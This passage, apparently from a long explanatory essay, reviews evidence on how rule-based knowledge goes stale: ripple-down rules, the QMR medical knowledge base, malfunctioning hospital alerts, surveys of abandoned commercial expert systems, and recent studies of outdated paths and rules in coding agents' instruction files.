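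The protection covers past cases better than future ones. The expert chose sickness based on two patients. If a later patient is sick but belongs under diagnosis 11, the program will assign her diagnosis 15, and the mistake will stand until somebody notices it. The method therefore needs an expert who checks the answers. Pathology suits it because specialists there already review results and comment on them routinely.

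### Results in the laboratory, and the limits

When the thyroid group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, it replaced 650 complex rules with about 550 simpler ones. Gaines and Compton report that the rate of adding rules rose from two a day to ten an hour. At those rates, the 550 new rules would take about 55 hours to add, and the 650 old ones would take 325 working days. The comparison calls for some caution because Compton helped to invent the method and because a rebuild is easier than a first attempt, since the cases were already on file. Still, having done the job before can't fully explain a roughly fortyfold increase.

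Experience with the thyroid program led to PEIRS, which interpreted chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney and was the first system built with ripple-down rules to enter routine use. A knowledge engineer helps set up such a system by deciding which facts a case should contain. The domain expert then adds rules while doing ordinary work, usually with little or no help. Richards credits this arrangement for the method's later commercial success, and lists further uses in help desks and email sorting. In the prediction's terms, one person has the duty, skill and authority, and is already looking at the cases.

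One limit of the original method is that it gives each case a single conclusion, which leads to repetition. Richards describes a knowledge base of five rules that identifies an animal as a frog, toad, leopard, panther or tiger. If the expert later wants it to also report whether the animal is a mammal or an amphibian, each of the five rules needs an exception with a combined answer, for a total of ten rules. A later version of the method needs only eight because it tests every branch below a successful rule and can return several conclusions.

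Repeating the same knowledge in several branches matters more when medical opinion changes. In the purer versions of ripple-down rules, nobody deletes or edits a rule, so experts can only make changes by adding exceptions. If a laboratory revised its view of what a low T3 means, the expert might have to add an exception in every branch that uses it. The comparison with stored cases would not help to find those branches. It keeps a change from spoiling an old answer, but if medical opinion on case 25 has changed, it preserves an outdated answer.

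Gaines and Compton also tried to automate the expert's choice of conditions. Their program, Induct, looks at the cases that have reached a given point in the tree and tries out possible conditions for a target diagnosis. Suppose a proportion *p* of those cases have the diagnosis, and a condition picks out *s* cases, of which *c* have it. The probability of doing at least that well by picking *s* cases at random is

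$$r = \sum_{i=c}^{s} \binom{s}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{s-i}$$

Induct prefers the condition with the smallest *r*. When a tenth of the cases have the diagnosis, a condition that picks out five cases and gets four right has an *r* of about 0.0005, so luck is a poor explanation. If it gets only one right, *r* is about 0.41, and the result could easily be luck.

Automatic induction lets software build and update rules from a large file of diagnosed cases, but only with the facts the file already contains. When two patients have identical records but different diagnoses, a human expert can think of something nobody had been recording and add it to the system. Gaines and Compton say automatic induction cannot do this from a database with fixed fields. Somebody also has to supply correct diagnoses for new cases, so the program still requires an expert who keeps up with medicine.

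### What five physicians changed in a diagnostic knowledge base

Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, gives better evidence of how quickly a medical knowledge base goes out of date than MYCIN or GARVAN-ES1, neither of which shows the rate. QMR's knowledge base, begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s for a program called INTERNIST-1, contains a profile of each disease with an average of 85 findings. Each finding has two scores, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often it occurs in patients who have the disease. Recent vomiting, for instance, scores 0 and 4 for alcoholic hepatitis because too many other illnesses cause vomiting for it to suggest this one, but most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have it.

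In *Evaluation of long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge base* (Giuse, Giuse and Miller, 1995), five physicians who had not built the knowledge base updated a total of 15 profiles. A review group revised each submission into a final version, which the researchers compared with the original. The process changed 16 percent of all entries, and 95 percent of those in one profile.

The most common changes were entirely new findings and new scores for how often a finding occurs. Laboratory results changed much more often than symptoms or physical examination findings, probably because laboratories adopt new tests while patients' symptoms stay much the same. An average rate of decay would therefore mislead a maintainer about which entries to check.

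The main reason for a change was new evidence in the medical literature, so much of the 16 percent was probably drift. But some changes may have filled gaps that were there from the start, since the physicians cited articles going back to 1944, decades before the project began. The figure also counts large and small changes equally, so moving a frequency score from 3 to 4 counts as much as adding a finding that changes a diagnosis.

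Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3 percent a year. If those changes fall evenly, 16 percent of the entries would change in about 6 to 17 years, and half in about 23 to 69 years. Digital reported changing about half of XCON's rules every year. The difference comes mostly from the subject matter, which the QMR team chose partly because it changes slowly. Miller says that knowledge of the best treatments has a half-life of only a few years, so a knowledge base of treatments would have taken far more work to maintain than one of symptoms and test results.

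Even this slow-moving subject took a lot of work to cover. To write a new profile, a contributor read 50 to 250 journal articles, which took two to four weeks of full-time work. If a thorough update took as long, the 15 profiles in the study would have needed 30 to 60 weeks. Miller estimates that building and maintaining the knowledge base took about 50 person-years in total. Jack Myers, the senior physician on the project, oversaw maintenance almost daily. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, he did what the team called an autopsy on the system to see whether a gap in its knowledge had caused the error. The team also reran its standard cases every two or three years and reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten years.

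Two of the team's practices addressed the problem Clancey had found in MYCIN. They kept medical facts separate from the instructions for reasoning about them, and from 1988 their editing program stored the evidence for each entry, including details such as "15 of 31 cases had this finding". A later maintainer could see why an entry was there and check whether newer studies agreed. In a test at seven sites, clinical experts using the program wrote very similar profiles of the same kidney disease. They all started from the same 109 articles, so the test measured how consistently they interpreted the evidence but not whether they would have found the same evidence themselves.

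The company that bought QMR no longer sells it. Miller, who helped write the program, suspects that sales faltered because doctors did not get enough training to use it well. Nothing in his account suggests that the knowledge had become outdated, so the product failed commercially even though good upkeep had kept its contents sound.

### Hospital alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Hospitals still use if-then rules in their electronic record systems to warn doctors about allergies and drug interactions and to remind them of overdue tests, a function known as clinical decision support. In *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) say that hospitals often neglect to maintain these rules and that even advanced institutions have trouble keeping them current.

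The most detailed evidence comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where Adam Wright (a different Wright from the AT&T engineer) was demonstrating the record system in February 2013. He chose a reminder for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The reminder should appear if a patient has taken the drug for at least a year and has had no thyroid test in the past year, but it did not appear for several test patients who met both conditions. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe what had gone wrong in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*.

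The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's code to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. A patient who began taking amiodarone in 2008 still had code 40 in her record, so her reminders continued. A patient who began in 2010 had code 7099 in his. When the system checked in 2011 whether he had been taking drug 40 for a year, it found that he had not and displayed nothing, just as it would for a patient who had just had the test.

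The medical knowledge in the rule remained correct, but its reference to a code in another system had gone out of date. The rule engine could not distinguish a patient who was not taking amiodarone from a code whose meaning had changed. Software normally reports an error when it tries to open a missing file, but a failed match was an ordinary result here, so it raised no error.

The effect was also gradual. No patient who started under the new code was due for a reminder in the first year, so the number of alerts did not fall during that time. It then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one replaced them. Wright and colleagues estimated the loss by fitting a straight-line trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, adjusting for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts for the period, but the system produced 23,519,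 so it missed about 9,800, or 29 percent. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can set off the same alert many times.

The group then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and investigated three more faults.

| Alert | Cause | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone patients | Drug code changed | About 9,800 missing alerts | More than three years |
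| Lead test for two-year-olds | Mistaken edit to the rule | About 177,000 missing alerts | 850 days |
| Reminders throughout the system | Software upgrade | About 860,000 unwanted alerts | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Drug classification service failed | About 70,000 unwanted alerts | 19 days |

Only the amiodarone fault is strictly a case of staleness. In the lead-test rule, someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status but left their values blank. The system treated the empty conditions as false, so the alert never appeared. Most likely, a knowledge engineer had opened the wrong rule. The gap may have been harder to see because Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for children and the alerts for other ages kept working.

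Alerts stayed missing for years, while unwanted ones lasted days or weeks. The difference had little to do with how serious the faults were. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and users complained immediately. They also complained almost at once about the antiplatelet alert, though staff took weeks to find the cause. Nobody complained about the missing lead-test alerts. Someone removed the faulty conditions about two years later without recording the change, and the researchers learned of the episode only from their graphs.

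The hospital's knowledge engineers were supposed to log every edit by hand, but the log had no entry for the lead rule since 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable. To reconstruct what had changed, the group had to restore old backup tapes and compare versions of the rule. Four cases at one hospital cannot show how common such faults are. Three of them came from a search for unusual graphs, which favours large or sudden changes and could easily have missed a fault as gradual as the amiodarone one.

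Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of such systems, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. Changed codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites, and so had software upgrades at the same number. Users' reports had uncovered faults at 24 sites, and ongoing testing at 9. None was totally confident that their checks would catch every fault before it reached a doctor.

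People who have had trouble are more likely to answer a survey like this, so 27 out of 29 is probably too high for hospitals in general. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the officers could count only faults that someone had found, and they relied on users, who rarely report an alert that fails to appear.

Later work found similar faults elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified malfunctions from a range of organizations and record systems and found the same patterns, including trouble after updates to codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collected nine faults involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream. Some of these faults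 produced unwanted alerts, and others suppressed alerts that doctors needed.

The Boston hospital's experience complicates the claim that upkeep fails first where nobody owns the text. A knowledge management team owned its alert rules and had good tools and a procedure for recording edits. But the amiodarone code belonged to another system, and the people responsible for the rule did not learn that the code had changed. AT&T's engineers had tried to prevent such surprises by getting early notice from product designers. A named owner can keep a rule correct only if somebody tells them when the things the rule refers to change.

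Wright and colleagues recommend that the tools for managing codes show which rules a change will affect before it is made. For amiodarone, a search for every rule containing code 40 would have been enough. They also recommend monitoring alert counts automatically, testing old rules after every change, and having someone other than the rule's writer test it. Monitoring would have caught the lead-test fault quickly because those alerts stopped abruptly. The amiodarone fault would have been harder to detect this way, because the loss averaged about eight alerts a day out of an expected 28 and built up over years. Running a test patient with a new amiodarone prescription, backdated a year, through the system every night would have exposed that fault on the first night after the code changed.

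## Surveys and a case study of why expert systems were abandoned

Digital and the Boston hospital both paid people to maintain their rules for years. Most of the first commercial expert systems did not last as long. *AI memories*, the recollections of an analyst who followed the industry in the 1980s, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the technical reasons for failure. But people who later investigated what had happened to individual systems mostly blamed management.

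### Gill's follow-up of the first commercial systems

Gill's *Early expert systems* (1995) examined how the first wave of commercial systems, built in the early and mid-1980s, had fared. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located an important subset of the systems by telephone, and collected detailed information on each.

Between 1987 and 1992 most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the other two-thirds disappeared at a steady rate, companies gave up about a fifth of the remaining systems each year. Companies also drop ordinary software when staff leave or plans change, so without a figure for ordinary programs of the same age we can't tell how unusual these losses were.

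Gill concluded that many of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic objectives. The most significant problems were managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the project ran into trouble when it passed from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted.

Losing developers and mishandling the move to maintenance are both failures of upkeep, which Digital avoided with a year-long training course for new maintainers. The other two problems, poor user acceptance and changed priorities, could end a system whose rules were up to date, but they are hard to separate from staleness. Users may reject a program because its advice is outdated, so a failure attributed to user acceptance may be caused by stale rules. A company that loses interest in a system may also cut its maintenance budget, and the rules then go stale.

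Self-report makes the causes even harder to sort out, because someone who sponsored or built a system will more readily say that priorities changed than that the program never worked well. The survival rate is also uncertain. Systems listed in a 1987 catalogue were probably better known than most, and a showpiece may get more support than an ordinary program or may have less practical use. Abandoned systems are also harder to trace by telephone, because the people who remember them have often left, so the true rate may have been below a third.

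Publications from the period are much more positive. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and reported that many had cut tasks from days to hours or even seconds. But companies tend to write about a system when it is new, and few later report that they have stopped using it.

### A 40-rule system at Mary Kay Cosmetics

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) follows one system at Mary Kay Cosmetics from its first prototype to its abandonment. The company had to choose packaging for each new or revised product and set its price. Mistakes were expensive, since the wrong container can discolour a cosmetic or let it seep through the wall. A team from marketing, product formulation, package engineering, purchasing, manufacturing and other departments made these decisions in meetings over six weeks or more.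 Designers often had to start before the formula was final, and marketing sometimes asked for a package that was impossible or too expensive, so the team had to begin again.

Graduate students at the University of North Texas built a prototype for free as a class project. The company then gave the university $11,000 to support students who built a production version. That version had just over 40 rules, although one member of the design team had expected to need about 500. It included a solubility calculator, a component that recommended packaging materials and further tests, and another that helped users design the package and estimate the product's cost.

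The director of package development took the program to meetings on a portable computer and ran it while his colleagues supplied the data. Everyone left with a printed recommendation and the reasons for it. The process took about four weeks less than before, and nobody reported a package design flaw in any product developed with the system. The company had intended the program only to support the team's decisions, but the team was soon meeting just to approve its recommendations.

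Mary Kay never trained an employee to change the system's rules, and its managers had shown no interest in having the university do so. Once the system was finished, the company kept no contact with the university or with Neuron Data, which had supplied the software used to build it. The IT department had played little or no part in the project and could not help. When the team needed new rules, nobody could add them. After the director left the company, nobody else championed the system or would pay for its upkeep. The team stopped using the system and went back to its old way of working.

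The director had taken responsibility for the system and had enough authority to get the team to use it, but nobody at the company ever had the skill to edit it. The rule base was small enough for one person to read in an afternoon, so the rule interactions that troubled XCON's maintainers cannot explain the failure. High cost is not a convincing explanation either, because a program that saved four weeks per decision would almost certainly have repaid the cost of training one employee.

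It isn't clear that any of the 40 rules had become outdated. Vedder and colleagues mention a need for new rules, not errors in the old ones. In the earlier example of a shop's help agent, the equivalent would be a new kind of product that no page covers, while the page on returns is still correct. The team also noticed the problem, perhaps because its members knew enough about packaging to see when the program no longer met their needs.

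Vedder and Prybutok worked at the university whose students had built the system, and Van Dyke had already published on it, so all three had some reason to praise the program and blame the client. They also relied partly on interviews from 1996. But their two central facts are hard to interpret favorably: nobody at the company could edit the rules, and the team went back to its old meetings.

### Eight Nokia systems after more than ten years

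In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (2002), Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen look back at eight systems, begun between 1986 and 1990, that they helped develop at Nokia Research Center.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Continued by a spin-off company from 1989 |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Its graphical interface survived in another product |
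| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to an independent company in 1992 |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | In limited, mostly experimental use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documentation | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans at a Finnish bank | Possibly still in use |

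Three of the systems had clearly ended, and the study explains two of these endings, attributing neither to stale rules. CabCon's rules could not produce a wide enough variety of cables, and users had no graphical interface for adjusting its proposals. DXCON configured several hundred exchanges, but Nokia stopped using it when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to the business.

The clearest failure of upkeep was in RFT, a system that survived. Its developers collected design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced ones could use them. The prototype was fairly easy to build, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem, and the part still in use is the interface for drawing circuits. Nokia Planner could schedule tasks automatically, but its users mostly preferred to arrange them by hand. Counting surviving programs therefore overstates how much of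 their stored knowledge survived, and this may also be true of some systems in the third that Gill found to be thriving.

RFT, NICAD and Nokia Planner, the most successful of the eight by number of users and length of life, all moved to independent companies. Nurminen and colleagues explain that a support tool brings a large manufacturer only indirect benefits, while a separate company can make the tool its main business. This fits the idea that ownership matters, though a good product is also more likely to attract a company willing to take it over. The new owners could also concentrate on the underlying software, which Nurminen and colleagues consider more stable and easier to maintain than the applications built on it.

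All eight systems worked in changing fields, although earlier advice had been to choose stable ones. Most covered a broad task roughly and relied on an expert to complete and correct the result. When the technology changed, a designer could compensate for an outdated rule. MATIAS was different because it answered questions about farm loans for bank staff who were not expert enough to check the answers. It had a few thousand if-then rules, mostly taken from written policies and regulations, and its developers had the usual difficulties maintaining such a large rule base. An outdated rule is more dangerous when users cannot check the answers, even if such rules are no more common.

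The group selected these systems because they were successful, so it had no failed systems for comparison and could not show what separates success from failure. It also acknowledges that its own culture may have biased the results. The group warns that an engineering system without proper maintenance soon becomes obsolete, although people who had built eight successful systems might be expected to play down decay. It also thinks that knowledge bases cost more to maintain than ordinary software, partly because expertise changes often and one small edit may require retesting the whole system.

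### What builders and researchers blamed

Duchessi and O'Keefe's *Evolutionary Steps in Expert Systems Projects* describes two successful projects, one at General Electric Motors and one at IBM. These projects had many of the things that Mary Kay lacked. Important steps included developing new expertise inside the company and reassigning responsibilities as staff moved. Top management support was critical in both companies.

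In *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, O'Keefe and Preece claim from experience that such systems "rarely fail due to technical problems". "Rarely" may be too strong, since the same review says that some fail early because of unresolved technical problems. They add that a system can also fall out of use because its task changes or stops mattering. They point out that XCON is remembered because the VAX sold well, while the systems that configured discontinued computers are forgotten. O'Keefe co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent evidence for managerial causes.

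In 2018, people who had built, sold or studied expert systems discussed the industry's decline at a meeting recorded by the Computer History Museum (2019). The market analyst Paul Harmon said that a knowledge base passed to another company would be out of date within a year or two. Feigenbaum had written a list of reasons for the decline years earlier, which included that companies were unwilling to pay for upkeep. He recalled that maintaining Digital's configuration system cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars.

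At about 3,100 changed rules a year, that comes to roughly $870 per rule. The yearly total is about a tenth of the lower estimate of XCON's yearly savings, so upkeep was clearly worth paying for. But XCON processed tens of thousands of orders. A company that used its system a few times a month would need much cheaper upkeep or very valuable decisions to justify the expense. Cost may therefore have led companies to abandon some small systems, even though it does not explain what happened at Mary Kay.

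Others at the meeting gave different reasons. Doug Lenat, a longtime AI researcher, said the tools were so complicated that customers turned off most of their features. Harmon thought the market had never been large enough. Feigenbaum described corporate IT departments that refused to run unfamiliar software. Peter Friedland, a company founder, objected to the point about upkeep, arguing that organizations do keep systems that preserve one veteran's scarce expertise.

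The participants were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and many had run the companies whose decline they were explaining. They mostly discussed why tool sellers went out of business, not why customers stopped using working systems. If-then rules outlasted many of the sellers. Harmon said that Wells Fargo once had about 300 people working on business rules, which are mostly procedures from manuals written as rules. Several of the companies that supplied tools for this work had previously sold expert systems.

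### How far stale rules explain the abandonments

About a third of the systems in Gill's survey thrived and several of Nokia's lasted for a decade or more, which suggests that systems in changing fields don't inevitably decay and die within a few years. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses and found that companies regarded upkeep as a serious but manageable responsibility. Their sample was not representative and most of the systems were simple, so the finding may not apply to large rule bases.

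The evidence that poor maintenance ended some systems is stronger. Mary Kay lost a useful program because nobody could add rules, and two of the main causes Gill identified concern the people needed for maintenance. Nurminen and colleagues also cite Millett and Powell's study of one company, which lists insufficient resources for maintenance among the main reasons for failure.

It is harder to show that having an owner kept a system in use. Companies assign people to the systems they value, and they are also least likely to abandon those systems. Systems with owners would therefore last longer on average even if the owners did nothing to keep the rules correct. The Mary Kay case is useful because the system had proved its value and still had no maintainer, but it is only one case. A better test would compare systems of similar value, some with a trained maintainer and some without.

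Abandonment is also a poor measure of whether the stored knowledge was correct. Quick Medical Reference went off the market even though its contents were well maintained, while the Boston hospital kept running an alert that referred to an obsolete drug code. A telephone survey can establish whether a company still uses a system, but not how many of the system's rules are out of date.

The packaging team had to choose to run its program, so the team could stop using it when it no longer met their needs. A coding agent's instruction file keeps loading even after the person who wrote it has left, so the agent can keep following the file after it has become stale.

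## How often the instruction files of coding agents go out of date

Instruction files provide better evidence than Gill's telephone survey, which could not show which rules had gone out of date. Developers usually keep these files in the same repository as the code, where version control software saves each set of changes as a commit. A researcher can therefore check whether a line was true when someone wrote it and find the commit that made it false.

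### How often developers edit the files

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the commit histories of 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories in which coding agents had done some of the work. Developers went back to most of the files at least once, since 67 percent of the files for Claude Code and about 60 percent of those for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot had more than one commit.

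Developers mostly returned to their instruction files to add to them. In a sample of 100 later commits read by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and only 19 deleted any. Developers can therefore edit a file many times and leave an outdated line in place. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, describe three such lines, each giving the old location of something that developers had since moved. Developers edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 more times without correcting those lines. In one of the projects, a second instruction file already gave the new location. Because the researchers were looking for lines that were still stale, these cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

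In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to sort more than 10,000 of these commits into corrections and enhancements, which would help show how many edits repair old instructions and how many add new ones.

Companies appear to edit their files much less. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that developers never changed 73.8 percent of the AI configuration files after first committing them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such file, and the histories covered about 14 months.

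The two studies counted different things, so the gap between their figures may have little to do with whether the code belongs to a company or a public project. Chatlatanagulchai's group looked only at the main instruction file, in projects where agents were already active. The company figure also includes settings, reusable commands and descriptions of specialized agents. Repositories with these more elaborate setups averaged about 16 files, so a team could revise its main file every week and leave a dozen others untouched.

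Neither study compared the text with the code, so neither measured drift.

### How many references point to something that is gone

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, made that comparison for a random sample of 356 public repositories. They used DOCER, an existing program for finding outdated names in documentation written for people. The procedure has four steps:

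1. Extract everything in the current instruction file that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code.
2. Search for each name in the code as it stood when developers first committed the file.
3. Search for it again in the current code.
4. Count a name as stale if it was there the first time and is missing now. Discard any name that was missing both times.

The first search found 18,048 of the names, and 230 of them, or 1.27 percent, had since disappeared. These were in 82 repositories, 23.0 percent of the sample. More than half of the affected repositories had only one missing name.

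DOCER also flags ordinary words that happened to occur in the code. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 genuinely stale, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. If the genuine cases are spread evenly, the share of repositories with at least one stale name falls to between 15 and 19 percent. The method also undercounts, because it misses names that developers added to the file later and that then went stale.

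Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, reports much higher numbers for 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub. His program could not find 32 percent of the file and folder paths that the instruction files named. Of the instruction files that named any path, 71 percent had at least one that it could not find. But the program looked for a bare file name only at the top of the repository and next to the instruction file, so it counted correct mentions of files in deeper folders as failures. When he left out bare names and some other unlikely candidates, the figures fell to 19 and 61 percent.

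Even the lower figures include files that the software creates when it runs and strings that are not paths. Gholinejad is promoting his own tool for catching this kind of decay, which gives him a reason to stress high numbers, though he also warns that an unresolved path does not prove an error. He found that files left unedited through more commits did not have more unresolved paths, which counts against drift as the main cause. Either drift explains only a small part of his 32 percent, or the false alarms are hiding its effect.

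*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) is the largest study and the most careful about false alarms. It examined 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 public projects and extracted 41,090 path claims. A path claim is a mention of a file or folder in the repository, such as a statement that a certain folder holds the database code. The study's program accepted a match anywhere in the repository and still found none for 5.3 percent of the claims.

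Ghimire then reviewed a random sample of 180 of the missing paths by hand, using labels that a language model had proposed. Only 42 percent were real errors. The rest were mostly examples, paths in the reader's own project, files that a build creates, or mistakes by the extraction program. The estimated rate of real errors is therefore

$$0.053 \times 0.42 \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percent. They did the same for the projects' READMEs, the introductory files that developers write for human readers. The program failed to find 12.2 percent of those paths, but only 29 percent of the sampled failures were real errors, which gives 3.5 percent. On the raw figures READMEs look more than twice as bad. After review the difference is small enough that the researchers call the two similar. Developers do give agents far more to keep correct, however: the READMEs in the same projects made only 1,857 path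 claims.

The table puts the three studies side by side.

| Study | What counted as a fault | Share of references | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholinejad | Path not found in a narrow search | 32% | 71% of files naming paths |
| Gholinejad | Same, without bare file names and other unlikely paths | 19% | 61% of files naming paths |
| Ghimire and Damian | Path not found anywhere in the repository | 5.3% | 28% of projects |
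| Ghimire and Damian | Real error, estimated from the hand-checked sample | 2.2% | not estimated |
| Treude and Baltes | Name present at the first commit and gone later | 1.3% | 23% of repositories |
| Ghimire and Damian | Path present when someone wrote the claim and gone later | 1.1% | 7% of projects |

Most of the fall from 32 percent to 5.3 percent probably comes from a wider search for each path, and hand-checking lowers the figure to 2.2 percent. That 2.2 percent still includes claims that were never true. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 44 percent of the real errors had gone stale and the rest were wrong from the start, which puts stale claims at about 1 percent of the total. Without the unconfirmed flags, Treude and Baltes's figure is about 0.8 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies used data that the same research group had collected.

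### How a 1 percent error rate reaches a quarter of repositories

A rate of 1 percent sounds negligible and a rate of 23 percent does not, yet both can describe the same files. Suppose each reference has a probability *e* of being stale, independently of the others. The probability that a repository with *n* references has at least one stale reference is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Suppose *e*, the chance that any one reference is stale, is 1 percent. Ghimire and Damian found an average of about 13 path claims per project, which gives a 12 percent chance of at least one stale claim. Treude and Baltes counted functions, libraries and scripts as well as paths and found about 51 references per repository, which raises the chance to 40 percent. A study that checks more kinds of reference will therefore report a larger share of affected repositories, even if each reference is no more likely to be stale.

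The actual shares were 7 and 23 percent, a little over half of what the formula gives. The main reason is probably that stale references cluster. Deleting one folder breaks every line that mentions it, much as one new product at Digital could invalidate a dozen XCON rules. One repository in Treude and Baltes's sample had 20 stale references. The number of references also varies widely between repositories, which lowers the actual shares further.

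The share of files with an error is the more useful measure for deciding whether to check a file. For a single task, the error rate per claim is a better guide, but only if the task depends on the claims in question. A stale line about the database code will not affect an agent fixing a spelling mistake on the login page.

### How claims go stale and how developers fix them

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, 1,151 of them (2.6 percent) went stale, or just under 1 in 100 claims per month. If that rate held for a year, about 11 percent would go stale. This is well below the half of XCON's rules that Digital changed each year and well above the 1 to 3 percent that Miller estimated for the findings of a typical disease. In projects where both READMEs and instruction files named paths, the two went stale at almost the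 same rate.

The yearly figure is uncertain because claims may not go stale at a constant rate. Among the stale claims for which the researchers could date the change, half had lasted 20 days or less, and only 16 percent had lasted more than three months. Ghimire and Damian infer that staleness comes early, perhaps because teams are still reorganizing the code when they write the file. That may be right, but they observed the typical file for only 67 days. Most claims therefore had no chance to go stale after three months, which would produce some of this pattern anyway.

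Claims in sections on the project's structure or architecture went stale about half as fast as claims elsewhere. This somewhat supports the idea that neglected files can stay accurate if they describe things that change slowly.

By the end of the study, developers had corrected or removed 706 of the 1,151 stale claims, or 61 percent. About 430 of those fixes, also 61 percent, came at the same time as the change to the code, usually in the same commit. In these cases, the file always matched the code, so no agent could have read a stale line.

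That leaves about 720 stale claims that remained in the files after the change. Developers later fixed about 275 of them, or 38 percent. The other 445 were still in the files at the end, and half of those had been stale for 59 days or more. Whoever moves the code is in the best position to correct the text, and if that person forgets, the line will probably stay wrong for some time. If 39 percent of stale claims continued to go unfixed, a year of changes would leave between 4 and 5 percent of a file's paths stale. The stale share in today's files, 1 percent, may be low partly because the files are young and it has not yet reached the steady level described by the XCON repair model.

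Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give two examples of late repairs in large, active projects. The first is from Supabase, a database company whose web dashboard, Studio, uses the programming library React. A Supabase commit message apparently shows that the error began when someone added a note to a skill file saying that Studio uses React 18, so agents should skip patterns meant for React 19. The commit lists Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. The developers later moved Studio to React 19 but did not update the note. For 13 days it steered agents away from the version Studio now used, until a maintainer corrected it.

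The cause was the same as in the Boston hospital's amiodarone alert. The text depended on a fact that people maintained elsewhere, and changing the fact did not change the text. An agent that followed the React note would probably write slightly dated code that still worked, so there might be no failed test to alert anyone.

The second example is from OpenAI's repository for Codex. Its AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to update a document that a developer had already deleted, and the maintainers took 24 days to fix the discrepancy. A simple program could have found this error at once by checking whether the document existed. The same program would not have flagged the React note, which did not name anything missing. The rates in the table have the same limitation, because they cover names and paths and do not measure how often files contain outdated statements about versions, conventions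 or the way a team works.

Xu and Wu measured each delay from the code change to the commit that corrected the file. These examples exclude errors that nobody had corrected, so 13 and 24 days are not typical delays. The 445 unrepaired paths are better evidence of how long an error can last.

### Rules that were broken on the day someone wrote them

Instruction files also contain dependency rules, which limit which parts of a program may use other parts or outside libraries. For example, a rule might be that user interface code must not use the database code directly. Ghimire and Damian searched their files for such rules and had a language model convert each one into a form that a program could check. After Ghimire reviewed them all, they had 184 checkable rules from 115 projects.

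The program reported that the code already broke 51 of the rules when they were written. Human review confirmed 33 of these, or 18 percent of all the rules. In most of the other 18 cases, the program had misread the rule or missed an exception. The true number may be higher, because the program had missed a violation in 5 of 40 sampled rules that had seemed intact.

Very little of this mismatch between rules and code was drift. The code later broke only 4 of the 133 rules it seemed to follow at first, and at the end it was still breaking 50 of the 51 rules it had broken at the start. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The researchers confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 commits that could have caused one.

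Two of the rules show why a team might write one that its own code breaks. One project banned MUI, a library of interface components, when 132 places in its code still used it. The team wrote in the file that it was removing the library, and by the end of the study only 74 places were left. Another project banned its business code from using a standard data-handling tool that the code used in 107 places, and the number was still 107 at the end of the study.

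It is fair to call such rules "wrong" only if we read them as descriptions of the code. The ban on MUI was inaccurate in that sense, but it was still the correct instruction for anyone writing new code. The second rule may be a plan that nobody carried out, or it may have exceptions that nobody wrote down. A later maintainer, or an agent that read the rule and then the code, would have to guess which. Clancey found the same difficulty in MYCIN, whose rules omitted the reasons for them. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of 22,854 popular repositories in which 74 percent of the directives to agents had no stated reason.

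Path claims can also be wrong from the start. Some instruction files described folders that a team had planned but never built, and others named files that seem to have been invented. Checking each claim when someone writes it would catch more than half of the real path errors and nearly all of the broken rules.

### Who looks after the files

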